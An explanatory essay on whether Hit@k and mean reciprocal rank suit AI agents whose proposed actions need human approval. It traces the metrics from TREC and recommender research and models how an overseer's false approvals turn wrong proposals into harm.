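# Whether Hit@k and mean reciprocal rank suit AI systems whose proposed actions need human approval

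## What the two scores measure and where they came from

Hit@k and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) score systems that answer a request with a ranked list, best guess first. Both depend only on the position of the first correct item in each list. They come from research on search engines and recommender systems, where a user typically wants one good result and loses only a moment on a bad one.

AI agents, which are language-model systems that act through software tools, can also produce ranked lists. An engineer with a failing server might ask an agent for repairs and get three candidates in order of preference, none of which runs until the engineer approves it. Both scores can be calculated for such a list in the same way as for search results. But they may not measure what an evaluator needs to know, because a bad repair runs if somebody approves it, whereas an irrelevant search result is harmless.

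A *proposal* is an action that an AI system suggests and that runs only if someone approves it. The *overseer* is the person who approves or rejects it. A *correct* proposal would do what the task needs without unacceptable harm. Any other proposal is *wrong*, whether it is useless or disastrous.

### Definitions and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator has $n$ tasks and the system returns a ranked list of proposals for each. Write $r_i$ for the position of the first correct proposal on the list for task $i$, and let $r_i$ be infinite if the list contains none. Hit@k is the share of tasks with at least one correct proposal among the first $k$:

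$$\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The *reciprocal rank* of a list is one divided by the position of its first correct proposal, or zero if there is none, and MRR is the average over all tasks:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the first correct proposal is ranked first for one task and second for another, and a third task has no correct proposal, then Hit@1 is 1/3, Hit@3 is 2/3, and MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2.

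Suppose a web service has become slow, and an agent proposes to (1) restart the cache, (2) roll back the last release, and (3) delete old log tables. The last release caused the slowdown, so only the rollback is correct. For this task, Hit@1 is 0, Hit@3 is 1, and the reciprocal rank is 1/2. If the first proposal were "delete the customer table" instead, the scores would be the same because the first correct proposal would still be second. But an overseer who carelessly approved the top proposal would lose the company's customer records, whereas approving the cache restart would have wasted only half a minute.

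| Proposals, in order | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart cache; roll back release; delete old logs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Delete customer table; roll back release; delete old logs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Roll back release; delete customer table; delete old logs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restart cache; delete old logs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row gets full marks even though the destructive proposal is in second place. The last two rows both score zero, so a system that offers two useless actions scores the same as one that offers nothing.

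One might hope that an evaluator could escape this by reporting both scores, or by choosing the better of the two. That does not work, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. If every list holds at most $K$ proposals, rearranging the definitions gives

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{\text{Hit@}K}{K} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\text{Hit@}k}{k(k+1)}$$

For lists of three, MRR is half of Hit@1 plus a sixth of Hit@2 plus a third of Hit@3. These weights sum to one, so MRR is a weighted average of the Hit@k values. Any change that leaves Hit@k the same at every $k$ therefore leaves MRR the same, even if it replaces a wrong proposal with a far worse one.

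### A search with one right answer

That property did no harm in an early and unusually well-explained use of MRR. This was in the "confusion track" at the fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in November 1996, which tested how well systems could search text that a scanner had garbled. TREC is a series of workshops, organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at which research groups run their search systems on the same documents and questions. The track's report appeared in the proceedings, *The Fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-5)*, edited by Voorhees and Harman.

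The organisers used the 1994 Federal Register, a collection of US government notices. Groups searched a clean copy, a scanned copy with about 5% of its characters wrong, and another with about 20% wrong. The collection held 55,600 documents, according to a later journal article, *The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (Kantor and Voorhees, 2000). Five NIST staff members each wrote ten search topics, including a request for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica. They tried hard to ensure that only one document could answer each topic. A file error removed one target document from the collection, leaving 49 topics.

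The track report in Voorhees and Harman calls this a known-item search, which imitates "a user seeking a particular, partially-remembered document". Each system ranked its best 1,000 documents per topic, and the evaluators recorded the target's rank, giving no credit for documents that only resembled it.

Averaging the raw positions worked badly when a system never found some of the targets. The organisers had to give those targets a nominal position (they used 2,000), and these invented numbers dominated the average. Reciprocals avoid this, since a missing target contributes zero. They also shrink differences that no searcher would care about. A slip from position 750 to 900 lowers a topic's score by about 0.0002, compared with 0.5 for a slip from first to second. And because each topic had one right document, the reciprocal rank equalled average precision, the measure that the rest of TREC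 already used. Precision is the share of examined documents that are relevant, so when the target is in second place, one of the two documents examined is relevant and the precision at that point is 1/2.

The organisers did not think MRR settled the comparison between systems, though. The same report sets out a small economic model. Let $S$ be the number of targets, $G$ the number that the system finds, $v$ the value of finding one, $c$ the cost of examining one document, and $r(i)$ the position of found target $i$. The value of a set of ranked lists is then

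$$V = vG - c\sum_{i\ \text{found}} r(i) - 1000\,c\,(S - G)$$

The last term accounts for the searcher who reads all 1,000 documents without finding the target. The ratio of $v$ to $c$ determines how much finding the target matters compared with ranking it high, and the report concludes that no single measure can cover every reasonable view of that ratio. In the track's results on the worst scans, a method from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology led almost throughout, but a George Mason University method briefly overtook it near the end of the lists, so the evaluators could not declare either system better for every ratio.

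This model is richer than MRR, but it also has no term for a wrong document that the searcher mistakes for the right one. For the slow service, it gives $v - 2c$ no matter which wrong proposal is ranked first. The omission is reasonable in a known-item search, because someone who half remembers a document will usually recognize it on sight, and a wrong document does no harm before the searcher skips it.

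### From documents to answers

TREC's eighth workshop used MRR to score a harder task, question answering. *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, by Voorhees and Tice, describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. According to NIST's slide *Question Answering Track*, the task had 200 short factual questions, of which 198 counted in the final scoring. For each question, a system returned up to five ranked responses, each with a short string of text and the document it came from. The format of five ranked answers lasted through TREC 2001, as Sakai notes, and the organisers changed the scoring the year after.

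NIST's slide *Reciprocal Rank* says in the measure's favour that it matches average precision when there is one relevant item, handles questions that get no correct answer well, and "averages well", though later writers on measurement dispute the last point. The slide also lists three limits. The scale is coarse, because with five answers allowed a question can only score 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 0. A system also gets no credit for giving several correct answers or for recognising that it does not know the answer.

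The last two were tolerable for trivia. A person who already has one correct answer to "who wrote this book?" gains nothing from a second, and getting a wrong name instead of no answer is a nuisance. These reasons don't automatically apply to an agent. Some tasks need several actions, and an agent that has no good idea what is slowing the service may do best to propose nothing, which is called *abstention*. MRR gives an agent no reason to abstain, because a wild guess might score above zero and can't score below it.

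A later slide on known-item search, NIST's *Known Item Search Evaluation*, adds that the sensitivity of MRR depends on the length of the list. On a list of 1,000 documents, a target in last place scores 0.001 more than a missing one. The gap is 0.2 on a list of five answers and about 0.33 on a list of three proposals, so an agent evaluation with short lists gives substantial credit to a correct proposal in last place. According to the same slide, NIST also reported the number of searches in which the target came first and the number in which the system never retrieved it. Divided by the total number of searches, the first count is Hit@1 and the second is 1 minus Hit@k, where k is the full length of the list.

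### The user the scores assume

MRR models a user who starts at the top of the list, recognises the first correct item on reaching it, and stops. To compare systems, the TREC-5 report describes almost exactly this process, with one imagined analyst per topic, all working in parallel. Each examines the documents on her list in turn, and "as soon as she finds the desired document, she stops working on this task". She never stops at a wrong document or passes over the right one.

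Hit@k assumes a little less about order than mean reciprocal rank does, but it depends just as much on the user recognizing the good item. It assumes that the user will read through $k$ items and does not mind where the good one appears among them.

The TREC-8 instructions told the assessors who judged the answers to imagine "a user who trusts the answering system completely". Such a user would take the first answer, right or wrong, and have no reason to read the other four. A correct answer in second place would therefore be worth nothing to this user, but MRR gives it a score of 1/2.

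The instruction concerned whether a response had to justify its answer, which a fully trusting user would not need, and did not describe how people move down a list, so it would be unfair to call the track's design contradictory. But the same evaluation still contains two different pictures of the user, and the difference matters for an agent's overseer. If the agent's first proposal is to delete the customer table, an overseer who behaves like the TREC-5 analyst would only have to reject it, while one who behaves like the trusting user would approve it and lose the table. In the second case only Hit@1 would be relevant to the outcome, and even Hit@1 would not distinguish a harmless wrong first proposal from a ruinous one.

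Voorhees and Tice found no serious flaws in the TREC-8 method, but concluded that the task should match an actual user task more closely.

### Hit@k in recommendation and knowledge graphs

Hit@k reached its present form partly through recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on a user's past behaviour. In *Evaluation of Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, Karypis (2000) used five datasets, including web-shop purchases, catalogue orders and film ratings. He removed one item at random from each customer's history, and an algorithm then saw the remaining items and recommended ten others. The score was the number of customers whose removed item was among the ten, divided by the total number of customers. He averaged the results over ten random splits. Karypis called this score "recall", but it is Hit@10 with one correct item per user.

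A miss in this test is weak evidence that the recommendations were bad. The customer may well have liked all ten, since the data record only what people bought, not what else they would have bought. The score is still useful for comparing algorithms because this noise affects all of them, and a poor recommendation does the customer almost no harm.

The name "hits@10" appears in work on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triplets such as *Paris, capital of, France*. In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, tested models that predict missing facts, using a ranking procedure from earlier work. They took a true triplet, replaced its first entity with each entity in the database in turn, and had the model rank the results by plausibility. Then they did the same for the last entity. Hits@10 was the proportion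 of cases in which the original entity ranked in the top ten.

Bordes and colleagues noticed a flaw that should also concern anyone scoring agents. Some of the substituted triplets were true, so a model lost marks for ranking them above the original. The researchers therefore computed the scores a second time after removing every competing triplet that already appeared in their data. With no change to their model, hits@10 rose from 34.9% to 47.1% on a set of facts from the Freebase database, and from 75.4% to 89.2% on WordNet, a database of word meanings.

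The slow service example could have the same problem. If switching off one new feature would fix the slowdown as well as the rollback does, an answer key that lists only the rollback would mark a good first proposal as wrong. For film recommendations, the evaluator can treat this kind of error as noise. For actions, the opposite error matters too, because a key that accepts any proposal that makes the service fast again might accept one that also exposes private data. Both scores depend on what the evaluator counts as correct, and for actions that decision involves harm as well as success.

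### How people approve an agent's actions

Unlike earlier generative AI, agents can act and directly affect the systems around them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) start from this difference in their companion report on agentic risk in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and they include human oversight among ten principles for managing that risk. One way to provide such oversight is to require approval before an action runs.

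*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent run its recommender systems. The agent prepares data, trains models and investigates why a number has moved. When it concludes that a setting should change, it drafts the change and sends a card to an operator in the company's chat application. The agent's process then saves its state and shuts down. Nothing further happens until the operator responds. The software then reloads the saved state, applies the decision and continues from where it paused. The cards record who approved which action and when.

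The designers give two reasons for keeping a person at this point. Some of the agent's diagnoses were reasonable in themselves but broke business rules that the agent could not see. Operators also sometimes had reasons for a decision, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze, that nobody had written down for the agent. Whether a proposal is correct can therefore depend on facts that only the overseer knows, which makes an answer key written in advance unreliable. The approval cards had so far been used only in an eight-day pilot of 16 runs with test users, so the account is good evidence of how such a system works but shows very little about how well people judge the cards.

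Ao and colleagues contrast their design with coding agents such as Devin and OpenHands. With those agents, they say, a person still has to review every generated line before it enters production, which means approving much smaller pieces and making many more decisions per task.

The overseer doesn't obviously face a ranked list in either arrangement. A card carries a drafted change, and the operator accepts it or doesn't. If a system only ever shows one proposal, Hit@1 is the only one of these scores that describes what the overseer sees, since Hit@3 also counts proposals the overseer never sees. A list can still arise if the system shows several alternatives at once or offers a new proposal after each rejection. The second case resembles a ranked list spread out over time, but a capable agent can use the reason for the first rejection to improve the second proposal. A score computed from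 a fixed list doesn't measure that improvement.

When there is a list, what the scores mean depends on how the overseer goes through it. In *first-approval review*, the overseer reads down the list and stops at the first proposal she approves. The TREC-5 analyst followed a similar procedure but, importantly, stopped at the first *correct* item. The two stopping points coincide when the overseer makes no mistakes. In the slow-service example, she rejects the cache restart, approves the rollback, and never reads the proposal about the logs. The reciprocal rank of 1/2 is then one over the number of proposals she reviewed.

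In *full-list review* the overseer decides on every proposal and may approve several. This suits tasks that need more than one action, or a daily queue of unrelated suggestions. The position of the first correct proposal is a poor measure of the overseer's work in this setting, because she reads all three proposals wherever the rollback is ranked. It is also a poor measure of the danger, because she may approve the rollback and then approve the next proposal, which deletes log tables that an auditor will ask for next month.

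A mistaken approval has a different effect under each procedure. Suppose the customer-table deletion is back at the top of the list and the overseer approves it by mistake. Under first-approval review, she stops there, so the table is deleted, the rollback never runs, and the service stays slow. Under full-list review, the table is also deleted, but she may still fix the service. In both cases the evaluator records a reciprocal rank of 1/2 and a Hit@3 of 1, the same as if she had rejected the deletion.

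## The view that the scores suit, because the overseer filters out wrong proposals

An evaluator may reasonably give a list of proposals the same score whether or not it includes "delete the customer table". The deletion runs only if the overseer approves it, and a competent engineer won't. On this view, the agent's job is to put a good option in front of a person, who discards the rest, so it makes sense to score the agent on the good option alone.

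Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but engineers who score ranked suggestions this way have made most of its points, usually in a sentence or two about their choice of metric.

### What the argument needs

Suppose two agents each propose three repairs for each of the same 100 incidents. Agent A's lists contain a correct repair for 80 incidents and Agent B's for 60. If the overseer always spots the correct repair, and rejecting the others takes her a few seconds, she will fix 80 incidents with A and 60 with B, whatever else is on the lists. Hit@3 is then the success rate of the overseer and the agent together. MRR is also higher when the lists get her to the correct repair sooner.

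This reasoning depends on four conditions:

- The overseer recognises correct and wrong proposals. She approves the rollback when she reaches it, and she rejects the deletion.
- Review is cheap, so a few wrong proposals above the correct one cost almost nothing.
- One correct action completes the task.
- The overseer stops there, as in first-approval review.

The last condition matters mainly because people make mistakes, and someone who stops early has fewer chances to make one.

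All four conditions concern the overseer and the task, so an evaluator can't check them by looking at the lists. The approval step is easier to guarantee, because software can enforce it. Ao and colleagues, who designed Tencent's approval cards, considered asking a person only when the model's confidence was low. They call that idea "superficially attractive but wrong" for their setting, because every training repair changes shared infrastructure. They also want the company to be able to trace a later failure to a particular approval. That is a good reason to require approval, but it would be just as good if the operator approved everything. An approval step stops rejected proposals from running, but it doesn't ensure that the operator rejects the wrong ones.

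The practical case for the scores is strong. Once an evaluator has an answer key, she can rescore every new version of a system overnight and compare it with its rivals on identical tasks. Asking people is much slower. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) reports interviews with 25 Microsoft engineers, who chose among candidate causes and fixes for incidents they had handled, with "none" as an option, and rated their choice from 1 to 5. Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so one round of evaluation took between eight and thirteen hours of skilled work.

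### Engineers looking for a guide or a cause

Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) give the clearest defence of Hit@k in *TSG Suggester*. Their system helps on-call engineers at Microsoft find the right troubleshooting guide when a cloud service fails. They tested it on 314 past incidents and 112 guides. The guide the engineer had used came first for 54.78% of incidents and in the top five for 82.48%. They reason that an engineer under time pressure will scan a handful of candidates but not fifty, so only the top five places matter. They recommend showing five guides instead of one because the engineer can "dismiss four wrong candidates in seconds".

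This is a small-scale version of the filtering argument, but Pan and colleagues also say that following a wrong but plausible suggestion wastes minutes while customers wait. The two remarks are compatible if engineers dismiss the obviously wrong guides in seconds and follow only the plausible ones. But then it matters how many of the other four guides are plausible, which Hit@5 doesn't measure. This is relevant to this collection because it includes near-duplicate guides that, according to Pan and colleagues, confuse engineers as well as search systems.

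Their results also qualify the claim that the scores make systems easy to compare. A method that used each guide's section structure slightly beat plain text search on Hit@1 (48.35% against 46.20%), a gap the authors put within sampling error, but clearly lost on Hit@5 (75.68% against 81.20%). Someone choosing between the two would first have to decide how many guides an engineer will read.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) bases its score on a person working down a list. Its agents investigate why one of Volvo's driverless haulage trucks misbehaved and return a ranked list of possible causes. A case counts as solved if any of the top three is correct, because an engineer can check them in order and stop at the right one. The engineer is checking diagnoses, not approving actions, but still has to recognise the right answer, and the study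 also shows that this can be hard.

Two engineers from the driving-software team rated the top three hypotheses for each of 12 past incidents. Both could see the actual fix. The more lenient engineer accepted at least one hypothesis in 9 cases, and the stricter one did so in 4. The ranks reported in the study imply an MRR of 0.67 under the lenient engineer's ratings and 0.24 under the stricter engineer's.

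Much of this is a difference in strictness, since the stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected. A more worrying case involved a truck that stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. The lenient engineer accepted the top hypothesis, although it pointed to none of the code that the fix changed. The third hypothesis did point to that code, but an engineer who stopped at the first convincing explanation would never have read it.

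Twelve incidents can't establish a rate, and matching code is an imperfect test of a diagnosis. In another case, both engineers accepted a hypothesis that matched none of the 17 files in the fix. An engineer on the job could also investigate a hypothesis before believing it, but she wouldn't have the answer beside her, as the engineers in this study did. The Microsoft engineers in the 2023 interviews also had the answers, because they had already resolved the incidents they were judging. Both studies therefore made recognition easier than it is for an overseer.

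### Playbooks, patches and power lines

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses Hit@k for suggestions that are closer to actions. Its benchmark, CyberTeam, covers 30 tasks in threat hunting, which means finding and stopping attackers in a computer network. Three of the tasks use Hit@10: recommending a response playbook, suggesting tools for patching a vulnerability, and finding relevant security advisories. For patches written as code, the benchmark checks whether the code passes tests. The researchers favour Hit@k because defenders are short of time and need relevant material near the top of the list.

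Hit@10 is an odd choice for that purpose, since a playbook in tenth place counts as much as one in first. MRR or a smaller k would fit the stated reason better.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 92.7% on playbooks, 98.2% on patching tools and 93.6% on advisories when the researchers guided it through a fixed sequence of steps. With only five worked examples in its prompt, it scored 74.4%, 80.7% and 68.5%. A language model compared each list of ten suggestions with the answer key and recorded a hit or a miss, and no human approved any of the suggestions.

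In a separate test, Meng and colleagues asked three security analysts to accept or reject outputs. The analysts accepted 79.2% of the playbook recommendations from a small specialist model, Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, whose best Hit@10 on that task was 67.2%. They may have recognised good playbooks that were missing from the answer key, or they may have accepted bad ones. The acceptance rates can't distinguish these explanations because they don't measure how often the analysts were right to accept a recommendation, which the filtering argument depends on.

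The other example concerns power grids, where current from a failed line shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained a model to predict how a simulated grid with 14 substations would respond to each available action. The options were to do nothing, shift output between generators, or reconnect a line.

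The model ranked the best action first in 68% of test states and in its top three in 88%. There were eight actions per state on average, so a random order would have put the best one in the top three about 38% of the time. Liu and Tian also report a pairwise accuracy of 0.72, which means the model put two actions for the same state in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairwise accuracy also reflects whether the model ranks a poor action above a terrible one, whereas the top-three figure depends only on the best action's rank.

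This controller also acted without human approval. It carried out its first choice in the simulator, observed the result and chose again. Across 90 test episodes, it cut the rate of complete grid failure from 53.3% with no intervention to 12.2%. The researchers could measure blackouts directly, so they didn't need the 0.88 to show that the controller worked.

One of their episodes shows what an operator would face if the same model produced a list for approval. Of eight possible actions, only reconnecting line 17 prevented a cascade. The model ranked it first, so the reciprocal rank is 1. But the model predicted almost the same peak loading for all eight actions, where anything above 1 is an overload:

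| Action | Predicted peak loading | Peak loading in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect line 17 | 1.731 | 0.870 |
| Shift generation, option 3 | 1.745 | 1.762 |
| Shift generation, option 2 | 1.750 | 1.762 |

An operator who saw these three options with their predictions would have had little reason to prefer the first, apart from its position. If she had slightly preferred shifting generation, perhaps because it seemed less drastic, she would have approved an action that ended in a cascade. The list deserves a full score for containing the right action, but it gives her very little help in filtering out the wrong ones.

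### Do people choose better from a shortlist?

The best experimental support for the filtering view comes from a game about forest fires. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a map to put out. An AI agent ranked the squares and hid those it rated well below the top-ranked one. The researchers varied the strictness of this cutoff, from showing every burning square to showing little more than the top-ranked one.

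At the best setting, which was fairly strict, players scored about 30% better than people who had a free choice. They also scored 2.3% better than the agent alone, even though the agent was far better than unaided people. So a machine that narrows the options and a person who picks among them can together outperform either one alone, which is roughly the filtering view's claim.

Two features of the game make it an easier case than approving an agent's actions. Players had to pick from the shortlist, so they never had to decide whether to reject every option. Every option also put out a fire, so a poor choice wasted a turn and let the fire spread elsewhere, but it was never destructive in the way that deleting a customer table would be.

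People in the game did much worse when they could choose from every burning square than when they chose from the shortlist. Yet the full menu would get a perfect hit rate, because it always includes the best square. Adding options can never lower the hit rate, so Hit@k cannot show when extra options lead to worse decisions.

*Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports that participants who could select only one action made faster and more accurate decisions than those who could choose among two, four or six, though they felt less autonomous. If approvals work the same way, a designer should show one proposal and report Hit@1. But this must depend on how good the top proposal is. In the Microsoft system, showing only the top guide would have hidden the right one in the 28% of incidents where it ranked second to fifth.

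### Hit@k as a diagnostic

Someone who doubts that overseers filter well can still defend Hit@k on narrower grounds. An agent can fail because it never generated a workable action, or because it generated one but another action was chosen. Hit@k separates these failures, even if it is a bad measure of the system's overall value.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Router*, build a system around this distinction. Their agent operates network equipment that runs SONiC, an open operating system for network switches, by typing commands. For each request, a language model writes five candidate actions. A smaller model then predicts what would happen if each one ran, and the system turns each prediction into two scores, $r$ for expected progress on the task and $\rho$ for risk. It carries out the candidate with the highest value of

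$$r - \lambda\rho$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily risk counts. By risk, the authors mean irreversible or highly disruptive changes. If one connection to a neighbouring router needs resetting, for example, a command that resets all of them should get a high risk score, because it may briefly cut off parts of the network.

They call the candidate set *covered* if at least one of its five actions would work. Since the chosen action always comes from the set,

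$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{covered}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{covered})$$

The first factor is Hit@5, which the authors call Recall@5. Suppose a user wants the detailed status of one neighbouring router. If all five candidate commands are invalid or give only a summary, no method of choosing among them will help, and the model that writes the candidates needs more information about the commands. If the right command is on the list but the system selects a summary command, the selection step is at fault. Recording only that the request failed does not distinguish these two cases.

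The researchers first trained the scoring on 300 past actions that people had labelled for usefulness and risk. They then ran a sequence of 140 requests with three sizes of the model that writes candidate actions. During the session, the system stored lessons from its successes and failures to improve later candidates, and retrained the model that predicts consequences. The candidates often included a workable action, but at all three model sizes the full system still succeeded more often than running the first candidate or taking a vote among five. With the middle-sized model, improving either the candidates or the choice among them helped, and improving both worked best. The researchers conclude that having a workable action among the candidates is not enough on its own.

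No human approved any actions in this experiment. When the chosen action failed, the agent could run the remaining candidates to learn from them, which an overseer would presumably want to be asked about. Risk affects which action the system chooses, but the main result is a success rate, which doesn't show how much disruption the failures caused.

The equation still holds if a person chooses. If the overseer can only choose from the list, Hit@k is an upper limit on how often the task can succeed. That makes it useful to a developer even when overseers make mistakes, because better reviewing can't make up for a low value. A high value is less informative, because two agents with the same Hit@k may differ a great deal in the second factor if one agent's wrong proposals are more tempting.

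### The comparison with pass@k

Code generation has a very similar score, and there the filtering argument works well. *Pass@k* counts a programming problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts passes a set of automatic tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the score its usual formula. A model makes $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ pass, and the estimate for that problem is

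$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all fail. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The attempts have no order, so pass@k is the average Hit@k over random orderings of them.

The researchers used 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. This method therefore found a working program for only about 57% of the problems that had one.

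A programmer with good tests can get the 77.5%. The tests can check a hundred attempts with little effort and without becoming less accurate, and only one attempt needs to pass. Bad attempts do no harm, because Chen, Tworek and colleagues ran all of them in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't damage anything else. Recognition is perfect by definition, since "correct" means "passes the tests". All four conditions of the filtering argument therefore hold almost automatically. A program that passes may still be flawed, however, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that scores of this kind depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

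Much of this changes when a person has to choose. The same researchers consider a tool that completes code as a programmer types, where no tests exist. They want to show her one completion, rather than five or a hundred, so as not to overwhelm her. For that tool, the 44.5% is the relevant figure.

Optimising for pass@k can also make the overseer's job harder. A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's attempts are. For one of the researchers' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More variety makes it more likely that at least one attempt works, but makes each attempt less likely to work. This is a good trade when automatic tests check the attempts, but an agent tuned this way would give an overseer more wrong proposals to reject.

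The most important difference is that a test checks a program by running it, whereas an overseer has to judge an action before it runs, because her job is to stop bad actions from running. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that a network command can look sensible but be wrong for the current state of the network, and that this becomes visible only after the command runs. The overseer therefore has to predict a result that a test would observe. An engineer who can first try each proposal on a copy of the system is in a much better position, and for her the comparison with pass@k is fair. But if the copy is good enough to settle whether a proposal is right, the trial on the copy filters out the wrong proposals and the overseer has little left to do.

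## The view that wrong proposals must count against the score

An overseer who can't try a proposal on a copy of the system will sometimes approve a wrong one. Hit@k and MRR don't measure the resulting harm, so a disastrous proposal lowers the agent's score no more than a useless one.

Current evaluations still use this kind of formula. *StepFinder* (2026) ranks the steps at which a team of AI agents may have gone wrong and is scored by MRR over the first three steps on the list. This score is reasonable for diagnosis, because a wrong guess only sends a maintainer to the wrong step. If the list contained repairs waiting for approval, the same formula would not count the damage a wrong repair could do.

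One fix is to report precision, the share of proposals that are correct. *Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025), which is about finding the files related to a software problem, reports it alongside Hit@k and MRR. Of the three, only precision has a term for false positives. But precision gives the same weight to wrongly restarting a cache and wrongly deleting a customer table. It is also undefined when the system proposes nothing. The objection to Hit@k and MRR therefore calls for a score that subtracts the harm of wrong actions from the benefit of correct ones.

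### What a list is worth when the overseer makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer uses first-approval review, so she stops at the first proposal she approves. The list has one correct proposal, at position $r$, and she always approves it if she reaches it. Let $B$ be the benefit of running the correct proposal and $H$ the harm of running a wrong one. The *review cost* $c$ is the time and attention she spends deciding on one proposal, in the same units as $B$ and $H$. The *false-approval rate* $f$ is the probability that she approves a wrong proposal when she reviews it.

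She gets that far only if she rejects all $r-1$ wrong proposals above it, which has probability $(1-f)^{r-1}$. Otherwise a wrong action runs and the correct one doesn't. She always reviews the first proposal, reviews the second with probability $1-f$, the third with probability $(1-f)^2$, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of reviews, $[1-(1-f)^r]/f$. The *net utility* of the list, meaning benefit minus harm and review cost, is then

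$$V(r) = (1-f)^{r-1}B - \left[1-(1-f)^{r-1}\right]H - c\,\frac{1-(1-f)^{r}}{f}$$

If the list holds $k$ wrong proposals and no correct one, its net utility is

$$V_0(k) = -\left[1-(1-f)^{k}\right]H - c\,\frac{1-(1-f)^{k}}{f}$$

An empty list is worth zero. These formulas are elementary probability and don't come from a published evaluation.

When $f$ is zero, the number of reviews is $r$ and the list is worth $B - cr$, which matches the economic model from the TREC-5 report. If review is also free, every list with a correct proposal is worth $B$ and every other list is worth nothing, so the average value per task is $B$ times Hit@k. The filtering argument is therefore exactly right about Hit@k for an overseer who never errs and whose time costs nothing. It is less right about MRR, because the position of the correct proposal makes no difference to such an overseer.

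MRR does fall as the correct proposal moves down the list, so one might hope that it allows for the risk of a mistake on the way. It does so only by accident. With $f$ at 5% and no review cost, the values are:

| Position of the correct proposal | Reciprocal rank | Net utility if H = B | Net utility if H = 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00B | 1.00B |
| Second | 1/2 | 0.90B | −0.05B |
| Third | 1/3 | 0.81B | −1.05B |
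| None, with three wrong proposals | 0 | −0.14B | −2.85B |

MRR scores a correct proposal in second place too low when a wrong action does little harm, but far too high when a wrong action does twenty times as much harm as the right one does good. In the second case, the engineer would be slightly better off without the list.

A weakness of the model is its assumption that every wrong proposal does the same harm and is equally likely to fool the overseer. If harm and false-approval rates vary, each wrong proposal she reviews adds its own false-approval rate times its own harm to the expected loss. A table deletion that one overseer in a thousand would approve, with a harm of 5,000B, then adds 5B. So does a plausible configuration change that one in four would approve, with a harm of 20B. As a defender of filtering could fairly point out, the most destructive proposals are often, though not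 always, the easiest to recognise. But even one that overseers almost never approve, like the deletion, can add as much expected loss as a less harmful one that they approve more often.

The model also assumes that the overseer's decisions are independent. Suppose that 5% is an average over twenty overseers, of whom one approves everything and the rest never make a mistake. The chance that a list of three wrong proposals leads to a bad action is then 5%, not the 14% that independence implies. Dependence could also raise the chance above 14%, for instance if an overseer who has rejected two proposals starts to feel that the third must be right. The effort of reviewing may also vary from one proposal to the next.

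### Two systems with identical scores

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both put the correct action first in six of them. In each of the other four, one agent proposes nothing, while the other makes three wrong proposals. Both agents score 0.6 on Hit@3 and MRR.

Take $f = 0.05$, $H = 20B$ and no review cost. The cautious agent earns $6B$. The guessing agent earns the same $6B$ and then loses

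$$4 \times (1 - 0.95^3) \times 20B \approx 11.4B$$

which leaves it at about $-5.4B$. The overseer rejects 95% of the wrong proposals she sees, and the company would still do better to switch this agent off.

The guessing agent breaks even, in the sense of being worth exactly as much as no agent, when $80[1-(1-f)^3] = 6$. The solution is a false-approval rate of about 2.6%. Even at a lower rate it is worth less than the cautious agent, unless the overseer makes no mistakes at all. The result depends heavily on the harm:

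| Harm of a wrong action | Guessing agent's net utility over ten tasks, at f = 5% | False-approval rate at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| B | 5.4B | None: worth something even at 100% |
| 5B | 3.1B | 11% |
| 20B | −5.4B | 2.6% |
| 100B | −51B | 0.5% |

The first row is the best case for the filtering view. If a wrong repair does no more harm than a right one does good, the guesses barely matter. If the 5% comes entirely from one overseer in twenty who approves everything, the guessing agent is worth $2B$ even at a harm of $20B$. But the guessing agent still never does better than the one that doesn't guess.

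### Scores that subtract for errors

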